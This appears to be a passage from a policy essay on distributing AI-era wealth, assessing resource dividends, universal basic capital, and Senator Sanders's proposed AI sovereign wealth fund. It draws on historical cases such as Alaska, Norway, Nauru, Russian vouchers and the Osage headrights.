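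A credit in rials doesn't protect people from rising prices the way five kilos of rice does. At the 3 million rials a kilogram that DW reports, a month's credit would buy a little over three kilos. A member of parliament complained that the government had expanded the list of goods the credit covered instead of raising its value. In some places the list included bottled water (Radio Farda's *غلبه گرانی بر ارزش کالابرگ*). In October, under a US blockade, the government was preparing a larger credit, according to Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026).

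### Tying the payment to something

Indexation means that the payment rises automatically with prices or some other measure. Without it, a payment keeps only

1 / (1 + *π*)^*t*

of its value after *t* years of inflation at rate *π*. At 40% inflation, half the value is gone in two years. Even at 3%, it loses 45% in twenty years.

Indexing a dividend to prices preserves what recipients can buy, but not their share of a growing economy. If the dividend starts at 20% of output per person and output per person grows by 10% a year after inflation, it will be about 3% of output per person after twenty years. A dividend set as a percentage of the fund's value would rise with the fund, but it would also fall when the fund lost value.

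Suppose a fund holds $100,000 for each member and pays $5,000 a year. It earns 5% a year after inflation, and then a crash cuts its value by 30%. The table compares three rules, with all amounts in constant prices.

| Rule | Payment just after the crash | Payment in the fifth year | What happens to the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of current value | $3,500 | $3,500 | Stays at $70,000 |
| 5% of the five-year average value | $4,700 | $3,400 | Falls to about $67,000 |
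| Fixed payment, indexed to prices | $5,000 | $5,000 | Runs out after about 25 years |

Averaging gives a family time to adjust, but it can't prevent the loss. People with no other income might be better served by an indexed minimum below the normal payment, say $3,000, with anything above it depending on the fund's value. That minimum would take 4.3% of the fund after the crash, which is less than the fund earns.

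### Oil money paid as salaries

The monarchies of the Persian Gulf share oil and gas money with citizens through government jobs, cheap electricity and fuel, free schools and hospitals, and often help with housing, rather than through equal cash payments. In Kuwait, about four in five citizens with a job work for the state. Foreigners do most of the work in private companies and make up nearly nine tenths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They have no claim on the oil, and many of them depend on an employer for the right to stay.

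A Gulf citizen's government salary is partly a dividend that she receives only if she goes to work. This arrangement gives her some of the structure and status of a job, which Alaska's cash dividend doesn't. But it wastes her time if the job isn't needed, and the best posts can go to people with good connections. A government facing an AI transition may well be tempted to create jobs like these, because voters who think of a cash payment as charity could accept the same money as a salary.

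These countries are among the closest cases to an economy where citizens' work matters little. Their rulers could run the oil industry and much of the rest with foreign workers, yet they have provided for citizens for decades. That is encouraging, but the rulers still need their citizens in other ways. They recruit officers and senior officials largely from the citizenry, and they remember that a revolution overthrew the Shah of Iran. In early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending and Kuwait gave each citizen 1,000 dinars, then about $3,600.

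Cuts have followed falls in the oil price. Saudi Arabia reduced public employees' allowances in 2016 and restored them the next year after many complaints. In 2020 it stopped a monthly cost-of-living allowance and tripled its value-added tax to 15%. Citizens could complain but had no national vote on either decision. The arrangement has been stable while the money lasted, but with very little accountability.

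### Norway and Nauru

Norway has the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. Withdrawals go into the government's budget rather than being paid out as dividends. Under a 2001 guideline, the government should on average spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, first estimated at 4% a year and since 2017 at 3%. Dividing 3% of the fund equally would give each person nearly $11,000 a year.

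A majority in parliament could abandon the guideline at any time, because it isn't part of the constitution. The guideline has lasted because the main parties support it and because people can see whether the government follows it. Parliament debates the fund every year. The finance ministry decides the investment strategy, and a separate arm of the central bank carries it out and publishes what it owns. The fund invests only abroad, so failing Norwegian companies can't lobby it for a rescue.

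Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, had no such discipline. After independence in 1968 it took over the mining of its phosphate, a valuable fertilizer, and put part of the income into trusts for when the phosphate ran out. For a while Nauru was among the richest countries in the world per head, with free services and no income tax. But the main trust shrank from about A$1.3 billion in 1991 to A$138 million in 2002.

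The government borrowed against the trust's assets to cover its deficits, and lost money on an airline, hotels and swindles. It also backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which closed within weeks in 1993. Creditors seized the remaining properties in Australia, including a Melbourne office tower, and landowners stopped getting the income they had counted on.

Nauru is so small that most people would have known someone in the government, so knowing officials personally isn't enough to protect a fund. The assets were thousands of miles away, and Nauruans had no reliable accounts of them. Norway also had advantages that rules can't supply. It was already a well-run democracy when it found oil, and its citizens still pay high taxes.

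### The objection from Speenhamland

Polanyi gave opponents of cash payments one of their favorite historical examples. In 1795, when bread was expensive, magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire agreed to top up the wages of poor families according to the price of a loaf. If the standard loaf cost a shilling, a man with a wife and two children was to have 7 shillings and 6 pence a week. If he earned 6 shillings, his parish would add 1 shilling and 6 pence.

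In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi argued that this kindness ruined the people it was meant to help. An employer could cut the man's pay to 5 shillings, knowing the parish would add another shilling. The man had no reason to work hard, because his family would get the same amount either way. Wages and productivity fell, Polanyi wrote, and self-respecting laborers sank into pauperism. He blamed the combination of the allowance and laws against trade unions, which kept workers from bargaining for better pay.

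The sociologists Fred Block and Margaret Somers reexamined the evidence in *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (2003). They begin with President Richard Nixon, whose plan for a guaranteed family income ran into trouble in 1969 after an aide gave him a memo quoting Polanyi on Speenhamland. They trace most of the story to a Royal Commission whose 1834 report relied on selected anecdotes and helped persuade Parliament to harshly restrict relief. Later research, starting with the economist Mark Blaug in the 1960s, found that top-ups tied to the price of bread were less common than Polanyi thought. Block and Somers find little sign that relief made farm workers less productive. They blame much of the rural misery on the fall in farm prices after the Napoleonic Wars and the loss of work such as spinning at home.

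It is hard to be certain about wages in parishes that kept poor records, and some employers probably did take advantage of the allowance. But an equal dividend stays the same when an employer cuts someone's pay, so the employer can't pass the cost to the public in the way Polanyi described, and a worker who earns another shilling keeps it. If wages collapse, the rest of the objection is also much weaker, because there is little pay left to undercut and little work for anyone to neglect.

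The 1834 change to poor relief is still a warning. The property owners who paid for relief had influence in Parliament, while the laborers who received it had no vote. When the owners tired of the cost, Parliament changed the law, and many families had to enter a workhouse to get help.

### How dividends do on the three tests

Dividend payments tend to continue, but they can lose value. Alaska's have survived oil crashes and changes of governor, and Iran's lasted through years of sanctions. Both lost much of their value, Alaska's through yearly votes on the amount and Iran's through inflation. An assessor should ask what the payment would buy in ten years if nobody did anything, and how many people would have to agree to reduce it.

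Alaska could make the dividend harder to cut by writing it into the state constitution. Fixing the amount in dollars would be risky, since a bad year could leave nothing for hospitals. A fixed share of the draw would be safer because the dividend and public services would shrink together. Dunleavy proposed a version of this in 2021, with half of the draw going to dividends, but the legislature didn't send it to voters.

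Cash does fairly well on accountability because an equal payment, like a fixed ration, is easy to check. An Alaskan can also read the fund's accounts and vote against legislators who cut the dividend. But in the Gulf, citizens can't easily find out how much oil money went to the ruling family, and in Nauru even the size of the trusts was hard to determine.

As Buchanan hoped, equal payments leave little room for capture, so the danger is in how managers invest the fund and how politicians divide the draw. Norway's rules protect the investments quite well. Protecting the dividend's part of the draw is harder, because everything Alaska's legislature does with the money is legal, and much of it is useful. The fund holds about $153,000 for each recipient, so an Alaskan may feel that she owns part of it, but she can't sell her part, and the courts won't stop the legislature from spending most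 of the fund's income on something else.

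## Giving each person capital and leaving the rest to markets

Under universal basic capital (UBC), a government gives everyone income-producing assets, such as shares in AI companies or in an index fund, and leaves markets to allocate goods as they do now. People still buy what they like at market prices, but they pay with income from capital instead of wages. If Alaska adopted UBC, each dividend recipient would own the $153,000 that the state's fund now holds per recipient. The assets would sit in an account in the recipient's name, and the companies in it would pay the recipient directly instead of through the state budget.

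The holdings would have to be large. A 40% tax on capital income could pay each American about $10,600 a year in today's economy. A person drawing 4% a year from her own capital would need $265,000 to get the same amount. For the whole country that comes to about $90 trillion, or roughly half of everything American households own. No government could buy that much at market prices, so it would have to take shares from companies or start early and build up the holdings slowly. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by a writer named Garman in which large firms hand part of their stock to a public fund that issues equal "supershares" to everyone. A firm's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, so it would gain nothing by moving its headquarters abroad.

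In their model, UBC can produce the same incomes as a basic income funded by a capital tax. But the tax leaves capital with a small group of owners, who have a strong incentive to keep resisting the tax. UBC makes ownership more equal, and people's holdings grow as the companies do, so legislatures don't have to keep raising a payment.

### Ranking arrangements by control

In their June 2026 essay, Trammell and Ho rank five ways of supporting people by how much control each gives them over capital, from least to most.

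| Arrangement | What recipients can do |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Hope that owners keep giving |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Common fund | Also act through the state as a shareholder, and share in profits wherever a company moves |
| UBC | Vote as shareholders and collect dividends themselves |
| UBC with "kill switches" | Also direct, shut down or destroy machines they own |

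Individual ownership lets people control their own capital, but a democratic fund that votes its shares aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than millions of people voting separately.

Trammell and Ho concede that the kill switches sound cartoonish, but include them to show what direct control would mean. If the owners of machines that produced 30% of output switched them all off, output would fall by 30%, the same loss assumed earlier for a strike. But one person switching off her own robot would achieve very little, so the owners would need something like a union. They would also have to trust whoever made the switches. The switches could also be immensely dangerous if they let the owners of a power grid destroy it.

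Even people who think control over capital makes citizens safer may not want the state to buy it for them. Trammell and Ho compare giving people capital instead of income to giving them food stamps instead of cash. Someone with a basic income could buy bonds, voting shares or a family farm, or she could buy no capital and trust that the next payment will arrive.

They weigh this freedom against the risk that people used to living on wages would save too little or invest badly. They also suggest that widespread ownership protects people other than the owner, because in a world of self-replicating drones, a few very rich owners could use their machines to dominate everyone else. The state may be able to manage some of these investments more cheaply, since small investors can't easily buy into private companies or coordinate their votes.

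Protecting other people is the best of these reasons. Democracies ban vote-selling for much the same reason, since someone who sells her vote for $50 also makes her neighbors less safe. The worry about bad investments is a weaker reason, because the person who makes the mistake bears most of the loss. The savings from doing things in bulk are at least as good an argument for a common fund.

### Vouchers in Russia and Czechoslovakia

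In October 1992 Russia's government began giving every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles, and nearly all of the country's 148 million people collected one. A holder could exchange it for shares in a state company at an auction, put it in an investment fund, or sell it. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the program, predicted that a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars, but vouchers sold on the street for between $5 and $20.

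The design let each company's workers and managers buy 51% of the votes before the public auction, at a price based on old book values, which inflation had left very low. Roughly three quarters of companies chose this option. By the end of 1994, workers and managers owned about two thirds of the average privatized firm, according to surveys by Joseph Blasi and colleagues. Workers held more of these shares than managers did, but managers could fire workers and often kept the record of who owned the shares.

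Outsiders who did get shares could do little with them. Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova describe in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000) how managers sold a company's output cheaply to firms they owned or issued themselves new shares. In 1994 the Krasnoyarsk aluminum smelter deleted a large outside shareholder from its register.

Some of the Russian oligarchs' biggest fortunes, in oil and metals, came not from vouchers but from auctions in 1995, after the public's vouchers had expired. In these auctions, banks lent the government money and ended up with its shares in the companies.

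Czechoslovakia tried harder to keep insiders from taking over. From 1992, adults could pay 1,035 crowns, about a week's wages, for a booklet of 1,000 points, which they used to bid for shares. Few people were interested until Viktor Kožený, a financier, advertised that anyone who gave his fund their points could get back ten times their money after a year and a day. Other funds made similar offers, and in the first round of privatization people gave funds about 72% of their points.

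Many people got back several times what they had paid. But banks in which the state still had large stakes ran most of the biggest funds, so a bank could lend to a company whose shares it also controlled, which gave it little reason to be strict with the company. Some managers stripped their companies of assets. Czechs called this tunneling, a word economists now use for this kind of theft in any country. Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and in 2010 a Czech court convicted him in absentia of fraud.

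In both countries, some people lost control without selling. A Czech who kept her fund shares for years could still find the fund empty.

### Land that owners could sell

The Dawes Act of 1887 shows what can happen over a longer period. Congress passed it to divide land that Native American nations held in common, typically giving 160 acres to the head of a family and less to single people and children. Supporters believed that owning a farm would make Native families independent. The government was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, and the owner couldn't sell it during that time.

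Native land shrank from 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. The government acquired about 60 million of the lost acres directly from the nations, often by declaring them "surplus" after allotment, and opened them to settlers. Individual owners lost another 27 million or so, around two thirds of what they had received.

Congress weakened the ban on sales long before the 25 years were up. From 1902 heirs could sell land they inherited, and from 1906 officials could declare an owner "competent" and give him full title early, sometimes without his asking. Full title made the land taxable. Families with plenty of land but little cash sold the land, or lost it when they couldn't pay the tax.

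A small rate of sale is enough to undo an equal distribution. If a fraction *s* of the remaining holders sell each year, the fraction who still hold after *t* years is

(1 − *s*)^*t*.

If 5% of the remaining holders sold their capital each year, about 36% of the original recipients would still hold theirs after 20 years. That share would be 67% if 2% sold each year, and 12% if 10% did. If the richest 1% of the population bought all the capital sold at the 5% rate, they would end up with nearly two thirds of what the government had handed out.

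Even sensible people would sell, because in any year some have a hospital bill or a debt that can't wait. The formula may exaggerate the losses, because the people most likely to sell do so first and those who remain may be more determined to hold on. But it leaves out children born after the handout, who would own nothing unless their parents had kept something to leave them.

### Shares that owners can't sell

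Growiec and colleagues conclude that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate UBC holdings, because otherwise the effect on income inequality would collapse. They want something close to an inalienable claim, a right to a share that its holder can't sell, pledge or lose to creditors. The ban on pledging matters because a lender who can collect all of someone's future dividends has effectively bought her shares.

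Alaska Natives have had shares like this since 1971, when Congress settled their land claims with about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. Most of the land and money went to new Native-owned corporations. Nearly 80,000 people got 100 shares each in a regional corporation, and most also got shares in a village corporation. The law banned them from selling the shares for 20 years.

As 1991 approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and their land. Congress extended the ban on selling shares but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. None of the 12 regional corporations with land has done so. After more than fifty years, Natives and their descendants still control these corporations and nearly all of the land. Under the Dawes Act, by contrast, Native owners lost two thirds of the allotted land in less than fifty years.

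The restriction on selling shares preserved ownership better than it preserved money. The economist Steve Colt estimated that in their first two decades the regional corporations lost the equivalent of about 80% of their original cash on business ventures. Shareholders couldn't sell in protest, and managers didn't have to fear a takeover. Regional corporations must also share 70% of their timber and mineral income with one another, which helped people whose own corporation's land had few valuable resources.

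People born after 1971 got no shares of their own unless existing shareholders voted to issue some. Several corporations have done so, and some of the new shares expire when the holder dies. Expiry is probably a better rule than inheritance, because if shares return to a common pool at death, the pool can give each newborn a full one. When heirs keep dividing something that is hard to sell, the pieces become tiny. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the US Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot from the allotment era that had 439 owners. A third of them received less than five cents a year in rent, and administering the plot cost about sixteen times what it earned.

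An inalienable share takes away a good deal of freedom, though. A woman whose share is worth $265,000 can't use it to buy a house or open a bakery. If she learns that she has a year to live, she still gets only $10,600. She also can't get rid of shares in a company that she thinks is cheating her.

In 1994 the economist John Roemer proposed a way to keep some of this freedom. Each adult would receive coupons usable only to buy shares in mutual funds. She could leave a bad fund for a better one but never turn the coupons into cash, and they would return to the treasury when she died. A government could also lock half of each holding for life and let people sell the rest from age thirty, say. A complete ban on selling seems hard to justify while most people still have wages. If capital were their only income, the ban would be much like the American rule against borrowing on future Social Security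 payments, which few people resent.

A ban on sales doesn't guarantee an income either. Many fast-growing companies pay no dividends because they reinvest all their profits, so an owner who can't sell would have nothing to live on. A fund could sell 4% of her shares for her each year, but after 20 years she would have only 44% of them left. Those might be worth far more than the original holding, but richer owners who reinvested their returns would own more and more of the economy. Growiec and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that UBC needs no further indexation. The state would have to keep adding new shares, including shares in companies that didn't exist when it started.

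### The Osage headrights

The Osage in Oklahoma had shares that were both valuable and protected from sale. When Congress divided their reservation in 1906, the Osage kept the minerals under it as common property. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll got a headright, an equal share of the income. In 1923, during the oil boom, the Osage took in more than $30 million, or over $13,000 per headright, many times what an ordinary worker earned in a year.

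On paper the Osage were among the richest people in the world, but many couldn't spend their own money without a guardian's approval. Federal law treated Osages with half or more Native ancestry as incompetent unless officials certified otherwise, and county courts appointed their guardians, usually local white lawyers and businessmen. A guardian could decide whether an adult woman could buy a car, then sell her one from his own dealership at an inflated price. Guardians stole at least $8 million before 1925, according to a government study cited in David Grann's *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017).

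Other people killed for the money. Headrights couldn't be sold, but a white husband or wife could inherit them. William Hale, a prominent rancher, had a nephew married to an Osage woman, Mollie Burkhart. Hale had two of her sisters murdered so that their headrights would end up with his nephew. The official count was at least 24 Osages and associates murdered in the early 1920s, and Grann found evidence of many more. Local officials did little. The Osage asked the federal government for help, and a court finally convicted Hale in 1929.

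In 1925 Congress barred people who weren't Osage from inheriting headrights from anyone with half or more Osage ancestry. But non-Osage people and institutions still own about a quarter of the headrights.

Legal title did not protect the Osage because they lacked standing in the courts that were supposed to enforce it. The county judges who were supposed to stop dishonest guardians had also appointed them. Anyone who designs UBC has to decide who may act for children, people with dementia and others who can't manage an account. These representatives shouldn't be able to trade with the owner or inherit from her. The owner also needs her own lawyer and access to an independent court, which someone removed from a dividend list needs too.

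### Trump accounts

The United States has begun to give children a little capital. Since July 4, 2026, it has offered investment accounts called Trump accounts to people under 18 with a Social Security number. Citizens born from 2025 through 2028 can get $1,000 from the government. Friends and family can add up to $5,000 a year, and an employer can provide up to $2,500 of that, according to *Trump Accounts draw more than $1 billion in family contributions* (Ramesh, 2026). The US tax agency requires deposits to go into funds that track an index of mainly American companies and charge at most 0.1% a year.

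Nobody can normally take money out of the account before the year the child turns 18. From then on, the account follows the usual rules for an individual retirement account, so the owner can empty it if she pays income tax and, in many cases, a 10% penalty.

*Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account* (Tronco, 2026) reports that parents had applied for less than a tenth of eligible children before the Treasury automatically opened more than 60 million accounts. An adult still has to claim each of these accounts, and *60 million children got Trump Accounts* (Paudel, 2026) reports that adults claimed fewer than 1% of them in the first week. The $1,000 requires a separate request, and about 1.7 million children, a quarter of those eligible, had received it by early December, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation cited in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026).

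Trump Accounts held more than $9 billion by December 1, the White House announced in *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). About 27 million accounts had money in them, so their average balance was around $330. Much of the total comes from donors. The largest, Michael and Susan Dell, have pledged $6.25 billion to give $250 each to up to 25 million children in areas that aren't especially rich.

The program's website projects that $1,000 could grow to $243,000 by age 55, but this assumes a return of more than 10% every year. At 7%, it would grow to about $41,000, or about $8,000 in today's money if inflation averaged 3%. At 18, the child would have about $3,400, worth $2,000 in today's money, and drawing 4% of it each year would give her $80 a year in today's money.

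Her classmate whose parents put in the full $5,000 every year would have about $173,000 at 18, roughly fifty times as much. So these accounts could widen the ownership gap between children. A real universal basic capital scheme would need public deposits thousands of times larger than today's average balance per child, and would have to include adults.

Britain's experience suggests that such accounts are also easy to cancel and forget. From 2005 the government gave most newborns at least £250 in a Child Trust Fund, with more for poorer families. A new government ended the payments within six years. Children kept the accounts they already had, but in 2024 the tax office said more than 670,000 young adults hadn't claimed theirs.

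### What scattered shareholders control

Trump accounts may soon hold shares in an AI company too. SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February. In November it promised one share to every active account, and Musk promised to match it, according to Sinkewicz (2026) in *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*. Two shares were worth about $290 at the mid-October price. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, had already pledged one share each to more than 2 million children, as Hoffman (2026) reports in *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*.

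Families can't refuse donated shares and generally can't sell them for five years or until the end of the year the child turns 17, whichever comes first. Almazora (2026), in *Musk’s SpaceX gift puts Trump Accounts’ stock rules to the test*, quotes the Treasury's hope that recipients will "feel that they have a stake in the fate of the corporation". But they will have hardly any say in how SpaceX is run. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives each publicly sold share one vote and each share of a second class ten votes. After the public offering, Musk held 82.4% of the votes and 42% of the economic stake, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Just Became the World’s First Trillionaire* (2026).

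This is becoming common in the companies that matter most for UBC. Anthropic's plan for its stock market listing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

Equal votes wouldn't solve the problem by themselves. Suppose 340 million Americans each own an equal part of a company worth $5 trillion. A decision that raised its value by 1% would be worth $147 to each of them, but the chance that any one person's vote would decide it is close to zero, so few would spend an evening reading the company's accounts. Index funds spare their customers this work by voting on their behalf. The funds approved for Trump accounts come from BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, so these firms would have the influence that comes with the children's money.

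In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means warned that when ownership is scattered among millions of small shareholders, managers can run a company for themselves. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, argue that a founder with extra votes solves this problem, because someone with a large stake is watching the managers. That may be enough for an investor who wants a higher share price and can sell if the founder disappoints her, but when the founder would rather spend the money on reaching Mars, it does much less for someone who can't sell and needs a dividend this month.

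Small owners could pool their votes by electing a trustee, or they could choose among competing funds, as Roemer proposed. Either arrangement could give them real influence if their shares carried full voting rights. But an elected trustee who votes for the whole country would be a central authority that somebody has to monitor, like the manager of a common fund.

### Stability, accountability and capture

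UBC does well on one part of the stability test, because dividends keep arriving even if the legislature does nothing. But the companies can stop paying them, and governments have taken private accounts before. In 2010 Hungary's government told people with private pension accounts to move their savings to the state or lose much of their future state pension. Nearly all moved their savings, and the state gained about $14 billion. In 2014 Poland took roughly half the assets in its private pension funds. Both countries held regular elections, and most of the account owners were voters who still had jobs.

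An owner can easily check her balance, just as an Indian family can weigh the rice it receives. She will find it much harder to learn whether the company is overpaying its founder, and without votes she can't do anything about it. UBC is therefore more accountable than a dividend only if owners can enforce their rights in court and have some way to vote together.

UBC removes one opportunity for capture, since no official handles the money each year. But it gives company managers, fund managers and guardians an opportunity instead, and such people ruined many of the owners in Russia, the Czech Republic and Oklahoma.

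A ban on sales could also put citizens' shares in a special class that a government can cancel without alarming rich owners. It would be safer to give citizens the same shares that billionaires and foreign pension funds hold, with the same votes and dividends, and to apply the ban to citizens' accounts rather than to the shares themselves. A company that cut the dividend would then have to cut it for every shareholder.

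## One proposal tested from start to finish

On June 18, 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill would require every large AI company to give the government half of its stock. A fund would hold the shares, and each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value on cash payments and public services. This is a common fund like Alaska's, which is based on oil, except that the government would also vote the shares and appoint directors to the companies' boards.

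FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action on the bill after its referral to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Columbia Gorge News found no cosponsors that week. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, though the general idea of sharing AI profits had supporters in both parties and in the industry.

Democrats won both houses in November, but unpassed bills expire when the old Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to introduce the fund again. He seems to have other priorities. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill he plans to bring back in January would instead pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) also describes a political strategy built around that ban. Sanders is set to chair the Senate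 committee on health, education and labor, which could hold hearings on a fund but doesn't write tax law. President Trump would also have to sign the fund bill, unless two thirds of both houses overrode his veto.

### Source: half of the stock

Sanders told the Senate that he wanted to tax "something that is far more valuable" than profits, Thomson Reuters reports. The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centers, the chips and computers in them, advanced robots, or AI models above a certain size. Including chips and robots is a good choice, since Growiec and colleagues expect hardware to earn most of the income in the long run.

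A company can't pay with existing shares. *An End to AI Competition*, a critique from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the government. Someone who owned 10% of the company would then own 5%.

The fund would get half of every class of stock, including the classes with extra votes that founders keep. If SpaceX's AI business kept its parent's share structure, Elon Musk's 82.4% of the votes would fall to 41.2%, and the fund would have 50%. This solves the problem of founders' extra votes, which would leave most small shareholders powerless. The rule would be harder to apply at Anthropic, where one special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The company would apparently have to issue a second such share, but two shares can't both carry 50.1%.

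Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but it would apply again whenever a company issued new shares. Suppose a company wants to sell $10 billion of shares to build a data center. It must also give the fund the same number of new shares, worth another $10 billion, for free. The data center must be worth at least $20 billion, or the existing private owners lose money. Companies could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting profits, but many young AI companies have no profits. The same rule covers shares paid to employees.

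The threshold creates another problem. A robot maker with sales of $199 million owes nothing, but at $201 million it owes half the company. The bill counts companies under common control as one, so a founder couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting the business in two, but she might keep the company from growing or sell it to a foreign buyer.

Sanders did anticipate some offshoring. If an American AI company moved its legal home abroad, the tax agency would generally still treat it as American if its old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers and a good part of its business stayed in the United States. This should stop most moves that exist only on paper. It does much less to stop founders from starting new companies in Singapore. The bill's definition can include foreign companies, but Congress can't easily make a Singaporean company issue shares to the US Treasury.

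Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI. For Alphabet, that could mean deciding whether a search engine that writes its own answers is an AI business. When the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s, the work took about two years.

Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, calls the tax a seizure of property. Owners would almost certainly sue on that ground, since the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. On the other side, an article from the LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, argues that the public should co-own the companies because their models would be worthless without training on everyone's data. That is a decent argument for a public share, but it doesn't show that the share should be half.

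### What the fund would pay

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at June 2026 valuations. Five percent of that each year is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

Employee compensation in the United States is about $16.4 trillion a year, or $48,000 per person, so the payment would replace about 2% of it. To replace all of it by paying out 5% of its value each year, the fund would need about $328 trillion, which is 47 times its estimated size and nearly twice what American households own today. The fund would take about 21 years to reach that size if it grew by 20% a year after inflation and payments, or about 40 years if it grew by 10%.

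The comparison is a little unfair, because AI companies would presumably be worth far more if their machines did everyone's jobs. If the companies covered by the tax earned half of all income in an economy the size of today's and paid it all out, the fund would receive a quarter of national income, or about $24,000 per person. But until AI companies earn vastly more than they do now, Sanders's $1,000 is only a small supplement.

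Even that $1,000 may be hard to collect. Under the bill, no payment can require the fund to sell shares, so most of the cash would have to come from the companies' dividends. Private shareholders would get the same dividends as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. The commission that manages the fund might choose to sell some shares, but the bill doesn't require it to.

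### Membership and form

The bill's findings describe AI as the product of humanity's collective knowledge and conclude that "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity," but the money goes to Americans.

It isn't clear who would qualify, even among people in the United States. The bill provides for payments to "the American people", which could exclude a Mexican nurse in Houston. It also promises a decent living standard to "every man, woman and child in the United States", which could exclude an American retired in Portugal. Congress would decide, and could decide differently each year, so a party could exclude all noncitizens with one line in a spending bill.

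The split between cash and services is also undecided. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* suggests cash payments of more than $1,000 "to start", with health care, education and housing to follow as the companies grow. Any part of the $350 billion spent on services such as clinics would reduce the dividend, as spending on schools does in Alaska now.

### Stability

Under the bill, recipients would get checks only if Congress passed another law each year to fund them. The bill makes 5% of the fund's value "authorized to be appropriated", which in American budget law permits the spending but doesn't require it. Sanders cites Alaska as a model, but the bill's own figures show that Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, which is a good reason to protect the amount better than Alaska does.

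Congress might even benefit from delaying dividends. Under existing tax law, federal trust funds of this kind invest spare cash in US government bonds. If that rule applied here, dividends that Congress didn't distribute would become loans to the government, which could spend the money on something else.

The fund would also hold shares in a single industry, while Norway's fund spreads its money over thousands of companies. Because the fund would own half of each AI company, it would bear half of the loss if those companies lost value. Sanders's office argues that "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government." Taxpayers wouldn't have paid for the shares, but people who lived on the dividend would lose income. The bill averages the fund's value over only one year, so a crash would reduce the payment quickly.

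### Who votes the shares

A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president appoints the members for five years and the Senate confirms them, but the president has to choose four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. No more than four members can belong to the same party. One has to represent labor, and others need experience in AI, privacy or running a large public fund.

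With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority, and it could pass a measure with the support of one other shareholder. Sanders wants people to be able to slow AI down, and half the votes might well be enough for that. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, also defend public stakes for both their civic value and the money.

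The critics expect politicians to use the votes for their own benefit. The economist Dean Baker, who describes himself as a big fan of Sanders, argues in *Why We Don't Need (Or Want) Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fun* (National Memo, 2026) that Trump has already used government power over businesses to enrich his family and suppress criticism. The American Action Forum worries that suppliers would compete for the White House's favor instead of competing to make the best product.

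The bill tries to prevent this by letting the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. That protection looks fragile, because the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for the head of a consumer finance agency in 2020, and in 2025 it let Trump remove members of two federal employment boards while they challenged their dismissals. If a president could fire commissioners at will, he would control half the votes in every large AI company in the country.

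Recipients would have very little control. They don't elect the commissioners, and the bill gives them no right to sue if the commission fails them. The commission has to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but paying people a reliable income isn't on the list. A board member who pursues those goals is immune from lawsuits, even if doing so costs shareholders money. An unhappy recipient could vote against her senator and wait for the commissioners' terms to end.

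She could at least find out how the commission voted, because it has to publish a full record every three months. It must also report each year on what commissioners do as members of company boards. As written, though, that report might cover nobody, because another clause bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner, and the commission picks other people for the fund's seats.

### Capture, and the trouble with owning what you regulate

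The bill has strict rules against personal corruption. Commissioners can't own AI shares, come straight from an AI company, or work for one for five years after they leave. The fund also can't bail out failing companies. The staff might still be outmatched, because the bill caps their pay at a federal rate below $200,000 a year, and lawyers and engineers at the companies they would supervise can earn many times that.

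A government that owned half of the AI companies would also have less reason to regulate them strictly. If a safety rule cut the companies' value by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,060 per American. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would have an incentive to keep these companies from ever failing. The American Action Forum adds that the companies could use the government's seats on their boards to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors.

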